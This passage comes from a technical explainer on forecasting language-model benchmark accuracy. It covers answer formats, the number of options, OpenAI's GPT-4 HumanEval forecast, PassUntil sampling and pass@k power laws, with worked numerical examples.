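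Averaging does help if the spread changes in a regular way. Total accuracy can then change fairly smoothly even when results on single questions are erratic. This may be why Krajewski and colleagues could forecast benchmark accuracy directly from compute, with an average error of about two percentage points on larger models trained with the same recipe.

Forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too might improve a forecast of accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually both rise as compute increases, which suggests that forecasters could fit a trend to each wrong option of each question. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such trends would hold for larger models and how much they would improve a forecast of accuracy.

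Small errors in these trends would greatly change the forecast of when the correct option becomes the most likely one. Suppose its log-likelihood is 1 below that of the leading wrong option, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the correct option's log-likelihood by 0.7 and the wrong option's by 0.5. The correct option will catch up after five tenfold increases. If the wrong option's log-likelihood actually rises by 0.6 each time, catching up will take ten increases, and if it rises by 0.4, about 3.3.

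### Forecasting log-likelihood and converting it back

Forecasting the log-likelihood of the correct option avoids these problems, unless the forecast is then converted to accuracy. Two-stage forecasts, which predict a loss or log-likelihood and then convert it to accuracy, depend on the wrong options at the conversion step. In the bell-curve example, a forecaster might predict the correct options' log-likelihoods perfectly and expect 84% accuracy. But if the log-likelihoods of the strongest wrong options rise by 0.5 more than they did in the models used to fit the conversion, the mean gap is 0.5 and accuracy is 69%.

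In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well different scores of small models predict the accuracy of larger ones. They trained 1,050 models, with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. They then used the small models to predict which of two collections would give the largest model higher accuracy, where guessing would be right half the time. For most small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted this at least as well as any other score. On two coding tests that were too hard for small models to show useful differences in accuracy, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct predictions from near chance to 80%.

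That advantage disappeared as the models approached the target size. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy and scores that penalize probability on wrong options tended to be better guides than the probability of the correct answer, which sometimes became a worse guide than it had been at smaller scales. Once models do well enough for accuracy to be informative, the probabilities of the wrong options evidently carry information that the probability of the correct one lacks.

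The effect of converting probabilities into accuracy is clearest on two maths benchmarks. No score from the small models did much better than chance at predicting which collection would give the larger model higher accuracy. But when Magnusson and colleagues instead predicted which collection would give the larger model a higher probability of the correct answer, they were right more than 80% of the time. The small models could therefore be used to predict progress on the maths problems, but not whether that progress would raise accuracy.

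Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better quantity to convert into accuracy. A proxy metric is a score that takes little compute to measure and stands in for accuracy on a particular task. The model reads an expert's worked solution, written in these experiments by a stronger language model, and the software compares the model's predictions with the expert's next token at each step. It might record that token's probability, its rank among all tokens, or how far it falls behind the model's top-ranked token. Ten such measures, each averaged with eight different weightings of the tokens, give 80 proxies. Unlike plain log-likelihood, some proxies take account of rival tokens, but these rivals come from the whole vocabulary rather than from the listed options.

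The team fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and tested how well they predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. It compared the proxies with two common predictors, loss on general web text and number of training steps. For each benchmark, it picked the proxy that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints. The errors below are in percentage points of accuracy.

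| Benchmark | Proxy | Loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints closely, but only the proxy's gave a good forecast. On average, the proxies more than halved the error, but they were the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. Each error was also measured at a single final checkpoint. The smallest errors must be partly luck, because Magnusson and colleagues found that retraining the same model with a different random seed could shift accuracy by around two points on most tasks.

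The test also seems to have been easier than a real forecast. Patel and colleagues describe fitting a curve from proxy to accuracy and reading off the accuracy at the final checkpoint, which apparently requires the proxy's value at that checkpoint. A forecaster with only the early checkpoints would have to predict the proxy too. The team tested that prediction separately on six harder benchmarks, over a fourfold increase in training, and the average error was 3% of the proxy's range. All of these extrapolations come from one 7-billion-parameter model and its further training, so they don't show that the curves hold across model sizes.

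### Letters or full text

Evaluators can present the same multiple-choice question in two formats. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the option-text format, also called cloze scoring, the evaluator appends each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities of the texts. The model then processes each option without the others, so the order of the options can't affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

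Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so scoring options by their text requires a rule for length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the option with the highest log-likelihood per character as the model's choice. Suppose an option of 5 characters has a log-likelihood of −4 and one of 18 characters has −9. The short option has the higher total, but the long one has the higher score per character (−0.5 against −0.8). Dividing by length can therefore change whether the model's answer is marked correct, but it only rescales the trend in the correct option's log-likelihood, because every model's value for that option is divided by the same number.

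The two formats give very different scores. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models without giving them any worked examples, and found these average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Letters | Option text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense when the prompt omits the options, which puts scoring by option text at a disadvantage on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Scoring by option text works better on HellaSwag, because continuing a scene is close to what language models do in training. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples often didn't close them.

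The answer format also changes the shape of the trend. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked the MMLU accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during training. When the model was scored on answer letters, its accuracy stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its score on option text. The option-text score improved from early on but later levelled off. A forecaster with results from only the first 400 billion tokens would have predicted no progress from the letter scores, and could not have told from the option-text scores how high the letter scores would go. The difference between formats can also be large in finished models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with option text.

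Log-likelihood can also be hard to forecast when the answers are letters. Once a model has learned that a letter comes next, it gives the four answer letters almost all the probability, so the correct letter's probability is nearly the same as its share of the four letters' total. A model that can't yet match letters to answers might give each letter a probability of about 0.25. Its log-likelihood will then stay near ln 0.25 = −1.39 until it learns to match them.

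Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and reporting the better score. This is fair to both weak and strong models, but it can bend a trend at the point where the better format changes. In their ARC-Challenge results, Llama 2 scores 54.2% with 7 billion parameters, measured with option text, and 67.3% with 13 billion, measured with letters. On a public leaderboard that used option text for both models, the scores were 53.1% and 59.4%. The leaderboard also used more worked examples and a different length rule, but much of the 13-point gain probably comes from the switch to letters.

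### The number of options

Each wrong option added to a question gives the model another chance to answer incorrectly. If each wrong option independently had a chance *q* of beating the correct one, accuracy with *N* options would be (1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1). A model with a *q* of 1% would score 97% with four options and 37% with a hundred. Cutting *q* to 0.1% would raise the four-option score by about 3 points, to 99.7%, and the hundred-option score by about 54 points, to 91%.

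Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among correct ones. They varied the number of options but used the same 30 faulty sentences as targets throughout, and drew new correct sentences 1,000 times for each target and each number of options.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
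|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% |

When asked to find the faulty sentence among four options, HyperCLOVA X Think beats A.X-4.0, but with a hundred options it loses by 35 points. Even after correcting for guessing, EXAONE's score falls from 74.9% with four options to 13.1% with a hundred. Tests with padded prompts suggest that the models struggled mainly with comparing so many options, and less with the length of the text. Some models relied on position instead. HyperCLOVA X Think picked one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence appeared there.

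The formula for independent rivals predicts these results poorly. From the four-option scores, it predicts that Gemini would score 67% and EXAONE 0.1% with a hundred options, far below their actual scores. A likely reason is that some faulty sentences are easier to spot than others, so a model can keep finding the obvious errors however many correct sentences surround them. Lee and Son tested only five models, and only the two Gemini models share a family, so their data are weak evidence of how the number of options changes the trend within one family. The data do show that a four-option score is not enough to predict how the same model will do with more options.

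## Leaving out the hardest questions: the GPT-4 coding forecast

When a model writes its own answers, there are no listed wrong options to complicate a forecast. But weak models rarely succeed on these benchmarks, and a forecaster can't fit a useful curve to scores of zero. OpenAI faced this problem when it tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write computer programs before it had finished training the model. It left out the problems that small models couldn't solve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents the forecast as a success, and it was, but it predicted something narrower than people often assume.

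### How OpenAI made the forecast

The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in Python. Each problem gives the model the opening of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic tests. Evaluators estimate the pass rate on a problem by sampling many programs and counting how many pass.

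OpenAI fitted the formula

−E[ln(pass rate)] = α*C*^(−*k*).

*C* is training compute, E is the average over the chosen problems, and α and *k* are positive constants that the forecaster estimates from small models. The left side is the mean log pass rate with its sign reversed. It is 0 for a model that always passes and grows as models get worse. Every tenfold increase in compute divides it by 10^*k*. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a formula of the same shape to accuracy, but they averaged first and then took the logarithm, the reverse of OpenAI's order.

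The table shows how the forecast works for an invented group of problems. The last column is the geometric mean of the pass rates, which equals *e* raised to the negative of the middle column.

| Compute relative to the large model | Mean of −ln(pass rate) | Geometric mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 4.00 | 2% |
| 1/10,000 | 2.83 | 6% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.71 | 49% |

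Each tenfold step multiplies the middle column by 0.71, so three more steps take it from 2.00 to 0.71. If the factor were 0.75, the forecast would be 43% instead of 49%.

OpenAI believed that the formula would hold for every problem in the benchmark, but very low pass rates are hard to measure. It therefore limited the fit to a set of models and problems in which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of samples. Presumably for this reason, it dropped the 15 hardest problems. It used the smaller models' results to divide the other 149 into six difficulty groups of about 25. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began. Every model in the fit was trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

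The published figure, titled "Capability prediction on 23 coding problems", shows the third-easiest group. GPT-4's result is very close to the fitted curve. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gives no numbers for these five groups.

This is good evidence that the formula can work over a very long range. A thousandfold extrapolation is far more demanding than the 6.7-fold one Krajewski and colleagues tested, and OpenAI registered the forecast in advance. But outsiders can inspect the forecast for only 23 of the 164 problems, or 14% of the benchmark. They also can't repeat it, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training compute or the number of programs it sampled per problem.

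### A mean of logarithms doesn't determine the pass rate

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full HumanEval benchmark, but OpenAI published no forecast of that score. This is easy to miss because the technical report and the launch post, *GPT-4*, both describe a successful prediction of the "pass rate" on a subset of HumanEval, while the figure plots the mean log pass rate.

Later writers have sometimes claimed more for the forecast than OpenAI did. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) credits OpenAI with showing that less than 1/10,000 of the computation is enough to predict GPT-4's task performance. That figure comes from a separate forecast of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code. For the programming problems, the gap in compute was a factor of 1,000. In its launch post, OpenAI said it was only starting to develop methods for predicting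 anything other than loss.

A forecast of the mean log pass rate doesn't determine the ordinary pass rate, because different sets of results can have the same mean log. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%. The logarithms of those pass rates are −0.11 and −6.91, with a mean of −3.51. A model that passed both problems 3% of the time would have the same mean log but an average pass rate of 3%.

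The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that passes each problem 20% of the time has a lower average pass rate than the first model (20% against 45%) but a better mean log (−1.61 against −3.51). The logarithm gives most of the weight to the hardest problem. When the first model improves from 0.1% to 1% on that problem, its mean log rises by 1.15, while its average pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point.

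A mean log does give a minimum for the average pass rate, which can't be lower than the geometric mean. Suppose the forecast for a group of 23 problems is a geometric mean of 49%, as in the invented example. The average pass rate is 49% if all the problems are equally hard for the model, but 96% if the model always solves 22 of them and almost never solves the last. Sorting the problems into groups of similar difficulty makes the second case unlikely, which is probably the best argument for OpenAI's groups. But problems that are about equally hard for a small model may differ in difficulty for a large one.

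To predict the full score, OpenAI would also have needed an estimate for the 15 problems it left out, which make up 9% of the benchmark. GPT-4 would score 67% overall if it passed 74% of the time on the 149 grouped problems and never on the other 15, but also if it passed 64% of the time on the 149 and always on the 15. Later grouping methods convert the forecasts for each group into a score for the whole benchmark.

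### How dropping unsolved problems flattens the curve

Under OpenAI's rule, every model must solve every problem, so keeping hard problems means dropping small models. Hu and colleagues report pass rates on two HumanEval problems for six small models trained with the same recipe.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 24 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
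| Problem 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

A forecaster can include problem 20 only by dropping the three smallest of the six models. The largest model in the fit is then only 3 times the size of the smallest, instead of 43 times.

Luck affects which problems are included. The exact values behind the table are all whole multiples of 1/1,600, so they seem to come from 1,600 programs per problem. If so, the 0.06% represents a single success. A model with a true pass rate of 0.06% would fail all 1,600 times in 37% of such tests, and problem 20 would then not qualify until a still larger model solved it.

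The rule also inflates the measured pass rates of the problems it keeps, because it drops problems that went unsolved by bad luck. Suppose a forecaster samples 100 programs per problem. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of going unsolved and being dropped. The measured rate averages 1% over all such problems, so the 63% that remain must average 1%/0.63, or about 1.6%.

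| True pass rate | Chance of no success in 100 samples | Average measured rate if the problem is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.05% |
| 0.3% | 74% | 1.16% |
| 1% | 37% | 1.58% |
| 3% | 5% | 3.15% |
| 10% | almost 0 | 10.0% |

The true pass rate rises tenfold from the first row to the third, while the measured rate rises only 50%. The smallest models look better than they are and the larger ones look about right, so the fitted curve is too flat.

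The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose a small model has a true pass rate of 1% on each of many problems, and a second model, with ten times the compute, has a true pass rate of 5%. By OpenAI's formula, a model with 1,000 times the second model's compute would pass 44% of the time. Now suppose the forecaster samples 100 programs per problem from each model and keeps only the problems that both models solve at least once. The mean of −ln(pass rate) for the small model is then 4.26, below the true value of 4.61. For the second model it is 3.10, above the true value of 3.00, because an unlucky count lowers the logarithm more than an equally lucky count raises it. Together, the two errors reduce the forecast from 44% to 30%.

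Drawing more samples makes zeros rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With 10,000 programs per problem, a forecaster would almost never miss a true pass rate of 1%, but would miss a rate of 0.01% about as often as they would miss a rate of 1% with 100 programs. Replacing zeros with a small number doesn't solve this either, because the choice of number is as arbitrary as the adjustment of perfect scores before taking log-odds.

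It's impossible to tell how much this bias affected OpenAI's forecasts without knowing how many programs OpenAI sampled. The effect may have been negligible for the third-easiest group. Whatever its size, the bias makes forecasts too low, so GPT-4 should have beaten them, but on the easiest group it scored below its forecast.

### Why GPT-4 may have fallen short on the easiest group

OpenAI doesn't explain the shortfall, but one possible cause is regression to the mean. The best results in a noisy set usually get worse when measured again, because some of them were partly due to luck. OpenAI sorted the problems by the smaller models' results, so its easiest group probably contained some problems on which those models had been lucky.

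A hypothetical example shows how this could distort a forecast. In a large pool of equally hard problems, a small model passes each problem 30% of the time, and a medium model with ten times the compute passes each 50% of the time. By OpenAI's formula, a model with 1,000 times the medium model's compute would pass 88% of the time. The forecaster doesn't know that the problems are equally hard. They sample 20 programs per problem from each model, put the one-sixth of problems with the best results into an "easiest" group, and fit the curve to those same results.

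| Results used to pick the easiest sixth | Small model's measured rate | Medium model's measured rate | Forecast for the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all problems) | 30% | 50% | 88% |
| Medium model's | 30% | 67% | 98% |
| Both models' combined | 40% | 62% | about 93% |
| Small model's | 46% | 50% | 62% |

The large model's actual pass rate is 88% in every row. It falls short of the forecast when problems are sorted by the medium model's results, or by the small and medium models' results together, but does much better than forecast when they are sorted by the small model's results alone. Regression to the mean could therefore explain the shortfall, but only if OpenAI's sorting favoured problems on which the larger of its small models had done well by chance. OpenAI says only that it used the performance of smaller models. The effect would be much weaker with hundreds of samples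 per problem instead of 20.

A second possibility is that GPT-4 did badly on one or two easy problems. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, and one such drop can greatly worsen the mean log pass rate. If a model passes each of 25 easy problems 99% of the time, the mean of −ln(pass rate) is 0.01. If its pass rate on one of them drops to 10%, the mean rises tenfold, to 0.10, although the average pass rate only falls from 99% to 95%. A test that rejects correct programs could have the same effect. The pass rates on each problem would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI did not publish them.

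Forecasters can avoid regression to the mean by using one set of samples to sort the problems and a fresh set to fit the curve. This doubles the compute needed to sample from the small models, but that is still tiny compared with the compute needed to train a large one.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Instead of dropping hard problems, a forecaster can keep sampling until even a weak model solves them. More attempts give the evaluation a finer resolution, which is the smallest success probability it can distinguish from zero. Hu and colleagues tested four small open models on two kinds of questions that are hard for models of that size: identifying a film from a string of emojis and reasoning about dates. With up to 10,000 attempts per question, the models solved most of the questions at least once.

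The team built a method called PassUntil on this observation. It samples an answer, checks it and repeats until *r* answers have passed. If this takes *K* samples, the estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 2, a model that succeeds for the second time on its 400th attempt gets an estimate of 0.5%. A question with a pass rate of *p* takes about *r*/*p* samples on average, so hard questions receive more samples than easy ones. The team capped sampling at 10,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on its other tasks.

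The probability that the model assigns to one reference solution is not a reliable substitute for the pass rate. It can be far lower, because many different programs can solve the same problem, and the model can produce even the same text from different sequences of tokens.

PassUntil's estimate of the pass rate, *r*/*K*, is too high on average. Hu and colleagues prove that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, which means only that it is the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. With *r* = 1, a success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%, and a success on the second gives 50%. Such lucky results raise the average estimate to 4.7% when the true pass rate is 1%, and to 26% when it is 10%. The exaggeration is proportionally greater at low pass rates, so it flattens the curve, much as dropping unsolved problems does. With *r* = 2, the average estimate for a true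 1% is 1.9%. The estimate (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which requires *r* to be at least 2, is correct on average. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2. The bias may not have affected their code forecast, since the figures for their two example problems from HumanEval look like plain counts out of 1,600.

To make that forecast, they trained seven models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on program code. They trained a second series of the same sizes on a mixture of code and other text. In each series they used the six smaller models to predict the largest. Their formula is

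pass rate = exp(−*cN*^(−α)),

where *N* is the number of parameters. Like the earlier formula of this shape, it follows from a steadily falling loss per token. It also assumes that a single correct answer dominates all others and that all of its tokens improve at the same speed. Neither is exactly true of programs, but the formula matched the six smaller models fairly well.

They fitted it in two ways. In the benchmark-level fit, they averaged the pass rates over all questions and drew one curve. In the question-level fit, they drew a curve for each question and averaged the forecasts. For questions that small models had solved too rarely for this, they predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relationship between loss and pass rate on easier questions.

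| Task and training data | Actual pass rate of the largest model | Benchmark-level forecast | Question-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji films, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The question-level forecast in the first row is the paper's best-known result, a prediction within 0.05%. That error is relative to a pass rate of 6%, so the forecast missed by about 0.003 percentage points, and a match that close must be partly luck. The other three question-level forecasts missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, while the simpler benchmark-level forecasts missed by between 9% and 21%. Fitting each question separately reduced the error on three tasks and increased it on the fourth.

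The last two rows best show what PassUntil adds. If the largest model had answered each of the 47 date questions once, it would most likely have got none right, and the smaller models would have been even less likely to get any right. A forecaster with only those scores would have had nothing to fit. A benchmark-level curve fitted to results from thousands of attempts per question came within a tenth of the right value.

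But the extrapolation was short, since the largest model had only about 2.5 times the training compute of the next largest, compared with a factor of at least 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast. A pass rate of 6% is also near the bottom of the curve. It is unclear whether the same curve would correctly predict when a much larger model reaches 60%, and Hu and colleagues list not testing models with 10 billion parameters or more as a limitation. They also published the forecast and the result together, so readers can't verify the team's statement that the forecast came first.

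### Accidental successes

At very low pass rates, a few questions that a model can pass by accident can determine the result. Hu and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the correct film title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", which even a tiny model will produce now and then. Large and small models had similar pass rates on these questions. If a model passed one such question 1% of the time and failed the other 40 every time, its average would be 0.024%, almost a tenth of the largest model's pass rate on the whole set.

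Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 film questions for this reason, and 3 of 50 date questions that a model could answer by copying from the text. A model could pass these questions without the ability being tested, whereas the ones OpenAI left out were too hard to measure. Hu and colleagues say they chose which questions to remove by inspecting the test, not by looking at the largest model's results. Removing them seems justified, but it is another choice that changes the curve, and it matters most where pass rates are lowest.

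The same concern explains why PassUntil needs a chance level of zero. On a four-option test, a weak model's small gains are hard to distinguish from sampling noise around the 25% that guessing gives. Detecting a rise from 25.0% to 25.1% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 750,000 samples. When guessing gives nothing, a model with a pass rate of 0.1% needs 1,000 samples on average to produce its first success. Hu and colleagues leave multiple-choice questions to future research.

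### Tasks that improved faster than the formula allows

Hu and colleagues also tried PassUntil on eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting the date 2015-10-22 as "!10!22!2015!". On three of the eight, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question. That many attempts can still miss a very low pass rate, since a model with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail all of them 37% of the time.

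On the other five tasks, performance improved faster than the formula allows. Under the formula, −ln(pass rate) shrinks by a constant factor each time the model doubles in size, but on these tasks the proportional reduction grew as the models got larger. To see how this affects a forecast, suppose −ln(pass rate) is 10 for the first model, and successive doublings multiply it by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

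| Model | Actual −ln(pass rate) | Actual pass rate | Forecast if the factor stays at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 0.005% | – |
| Second | 8.0 | 0.03% | – |
| Third | 5.6 | 0.4% | – |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Fifth | 1.7 | 19% | 6.4% |

The forecaster has measured all three small models precisely and still underestimates the fifth by a factor of three. With finer measurement, the small models no longer all score zero, but the forecaster still can't tell how the curve will bend later.

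Hu and colleagues considered two explanations for the acceleration they saw. The first is that these tasks require several steps, and the model has to get all of them right. But they prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves at a constant or slowing rate, because the slowest-improving step increasingly holds it back. The second is that a model contains several internal mechanisms that can solve the task. If one starts out weaker but improves faster, it eventually takes over, and progress speeds up.

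A curve based on two such mechanisms matched the data better than the original formula. That is weak evidence, because the new curve has four adjustable constants instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. Each task also had only 20 questions, so one or two unusual questions can dominate the average, no matter how many times each question is attempted. The team calls its test of the explanation superficial and notes that it fitted these curves after the fact.

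Forecasters still struggle to use weak models' scores because, as Patel and colleagues point out, small models and early training checkpoints can have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tests, which leaves no ranking to fit a curve to. Repeated sampling is also practical only when answers are easy to check. With 10,000 attempts on each of HumanEval's 164 problems, a forecaster might have to run about 1.6 million programs per model. If judging an answer takes a human expert or a laboratory experiment, even a hundred attempts could be too expensive.

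### Registered forecasts since GPT-4

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. GPT-4's result on a test called Hindsight Neglect is one reason to want such forecasts, because accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew and GPT-4 reversed the trend. No leading developer seems to have published a comparable registered forecast of benchmark scores since, although companies may well make them internally.

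Academics and open projects have registered some forecasts. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted curves to existing public models, registered the curves and committed to reporting how well they predict future models. Some of the curves cover abilities that others had described as emergent. This method lets outsiders make forecasts without training any models, but they can't control how future models will differ from the ones they fitted.

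Forecasting surveys instead ask people to predict scores at a certain date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites predictions of that year's benchmark results, and describes the combined forecast for 2025 as about right on benchmarks. Participants can use any information, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that a particular formula works.

The closest successors to OpenAI's exercise come from Marin, the open project behind the Delphi models, but its registered forecasts are of loss. After the Delphi forecast, the team registered a forecast that another run of 10²³ FLOP would finish with a loss of 2.252. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes the model as having 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The run finished with a lower loss than forecast, which is good for the model's developers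 but is as much a forecasting error as an equally large miss in the other direction.

Marin also forecasts scores on HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU in two stages, using an S-curve fitted to other developers' models to convert to accuracy. The Delphi page describes only the loss forecast as registered. Registering the benchmark forecasts too would test the conversion. For HumanEval, it would also test a forecast of the ordinary pass rate, which OpenAI's published forecast did not include.

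## Averaging over questions of unequal difficulty

OpenAI fitted a separate curve to each of its six difficulty groups. Most forecasters fit one curve to a benchmark's average score, which can follow a differently shaped curve from the score on any individual question.

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and each tenfold increase in compute raises a model's log-odds of a correct answer by 3 on every question. The model reaches 50% accuracy on the easy questions after one tenfold increase and on the hard ones after five.

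| Tenfold increases | Easy questions | Hard questions | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

After three increases, the model has finished learning half of the benchmark's questions and has hardly begun to learn the other half. Its average score therefore seems to have levelled off at 50%, although no individual question has levelled off at that value. A forecaster who sees only the average might wrongly blame errors in the answer keys.

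### How a few hard questions slow the average

The effect is easiest to calculate for repeated attempts at the same questions. If a model's pass rate on a question is *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. But when researchers gave models thousands of attempts at maths problems, the benchmark average, pass@*k*, improved much more slowly. It followed the power law −ln(pass@*k*) = *ak*^(−*b*), in which each doubling of *k* shrinks the left side by the same factor.

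*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how exponential curves for single problems can average to a power law. In its simplest case, pass rates *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Dropping the questions with pass rates below 0.1 changes this to 0.9^*k*/(*k* + 1).

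| Attempts | Failure on one question with *p* = 50% | Average failure, all questions | Average failure without the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 0.00003% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 |

After 100 attempts, leaving out the hardest tenth of the questions reduces the average failure rate by a factor of about 38,000. The model has solved nearly all the other questions by then, so the hardest tenth accounts for 99.998% of the remaining failures. Leaving them out also changes how the failure rate falls with more attempts, from a power law to something close to an exponential.

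Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* at large *k* if and only if the density of questions with pass rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near *p* = 0. An even spread gives *b* = 1, and exponents below 1 mean that questions are concentrated near a pass rate of zero. For the Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the fitted exponents range from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. To halve −ln(pass@*k*), the smallest model needs about 36 times as many attempts and the largest 6.5 times as many.

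Extending a line fitted to only a few attempts is therefore risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the failure rate may be a sum of two power laws, with the initially larger term shrinking faster. If the failure rate after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.02/*k*^0.1, a straight line on logarithmic axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a rate of 0.016% at 10,000 attempts. The actual rate is 0.8%, or 50 times as high, because nearly all of it comes from the second term by then.

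Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how pass rates are distributed over the questions. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each question and calculate pass@*k* from the result. They also allocate more of their samples to the hardest questions, which matter most at large *k*. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per question than those of the earlier methods.

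But the assumed distribution supplies information that the samples may not contain. If a forecaster draws one sample per question and half the answers are correct, the model might have a 50% chance of passing each question, or it might always pass half the questions and always fail the rest. Its pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. The forecaster could not distinguish the two cases by testing more questions once each, no matter how many.

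Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that when a forecaster pools the success counts from *n* samples per question, the counts determine pass@*k* up to *k* = *n*. For larger *k*, the counts usually leave a range of possible values, however many questions the benchmark has. They construct two sets of pass rates that give identical counts with 64 samples per question. As *k* grows, the failure rate falls as a power law in one set and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

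They measured this range on four public sets of results with 10,000 attempts per question. With 16 samples per question, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 samples, the range for the two MATH sets narrowed to about 3%, so a moderate increase in sampling can greatly reduce the uncertainty. These ranges would be wider if they included the ordinary noise from having few questions.

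On GSM8K, one of the 127 questions has a pass rate of 0.13%, and all the others are above 20%. After 1,000 attempts, the average failure rate across questions is 0.2%, and practically all of it comes from that one question. The beta method fits a smooth distribution, which can easily miss a lone outlier, and it underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

### Averaging losses and averaging pass rates

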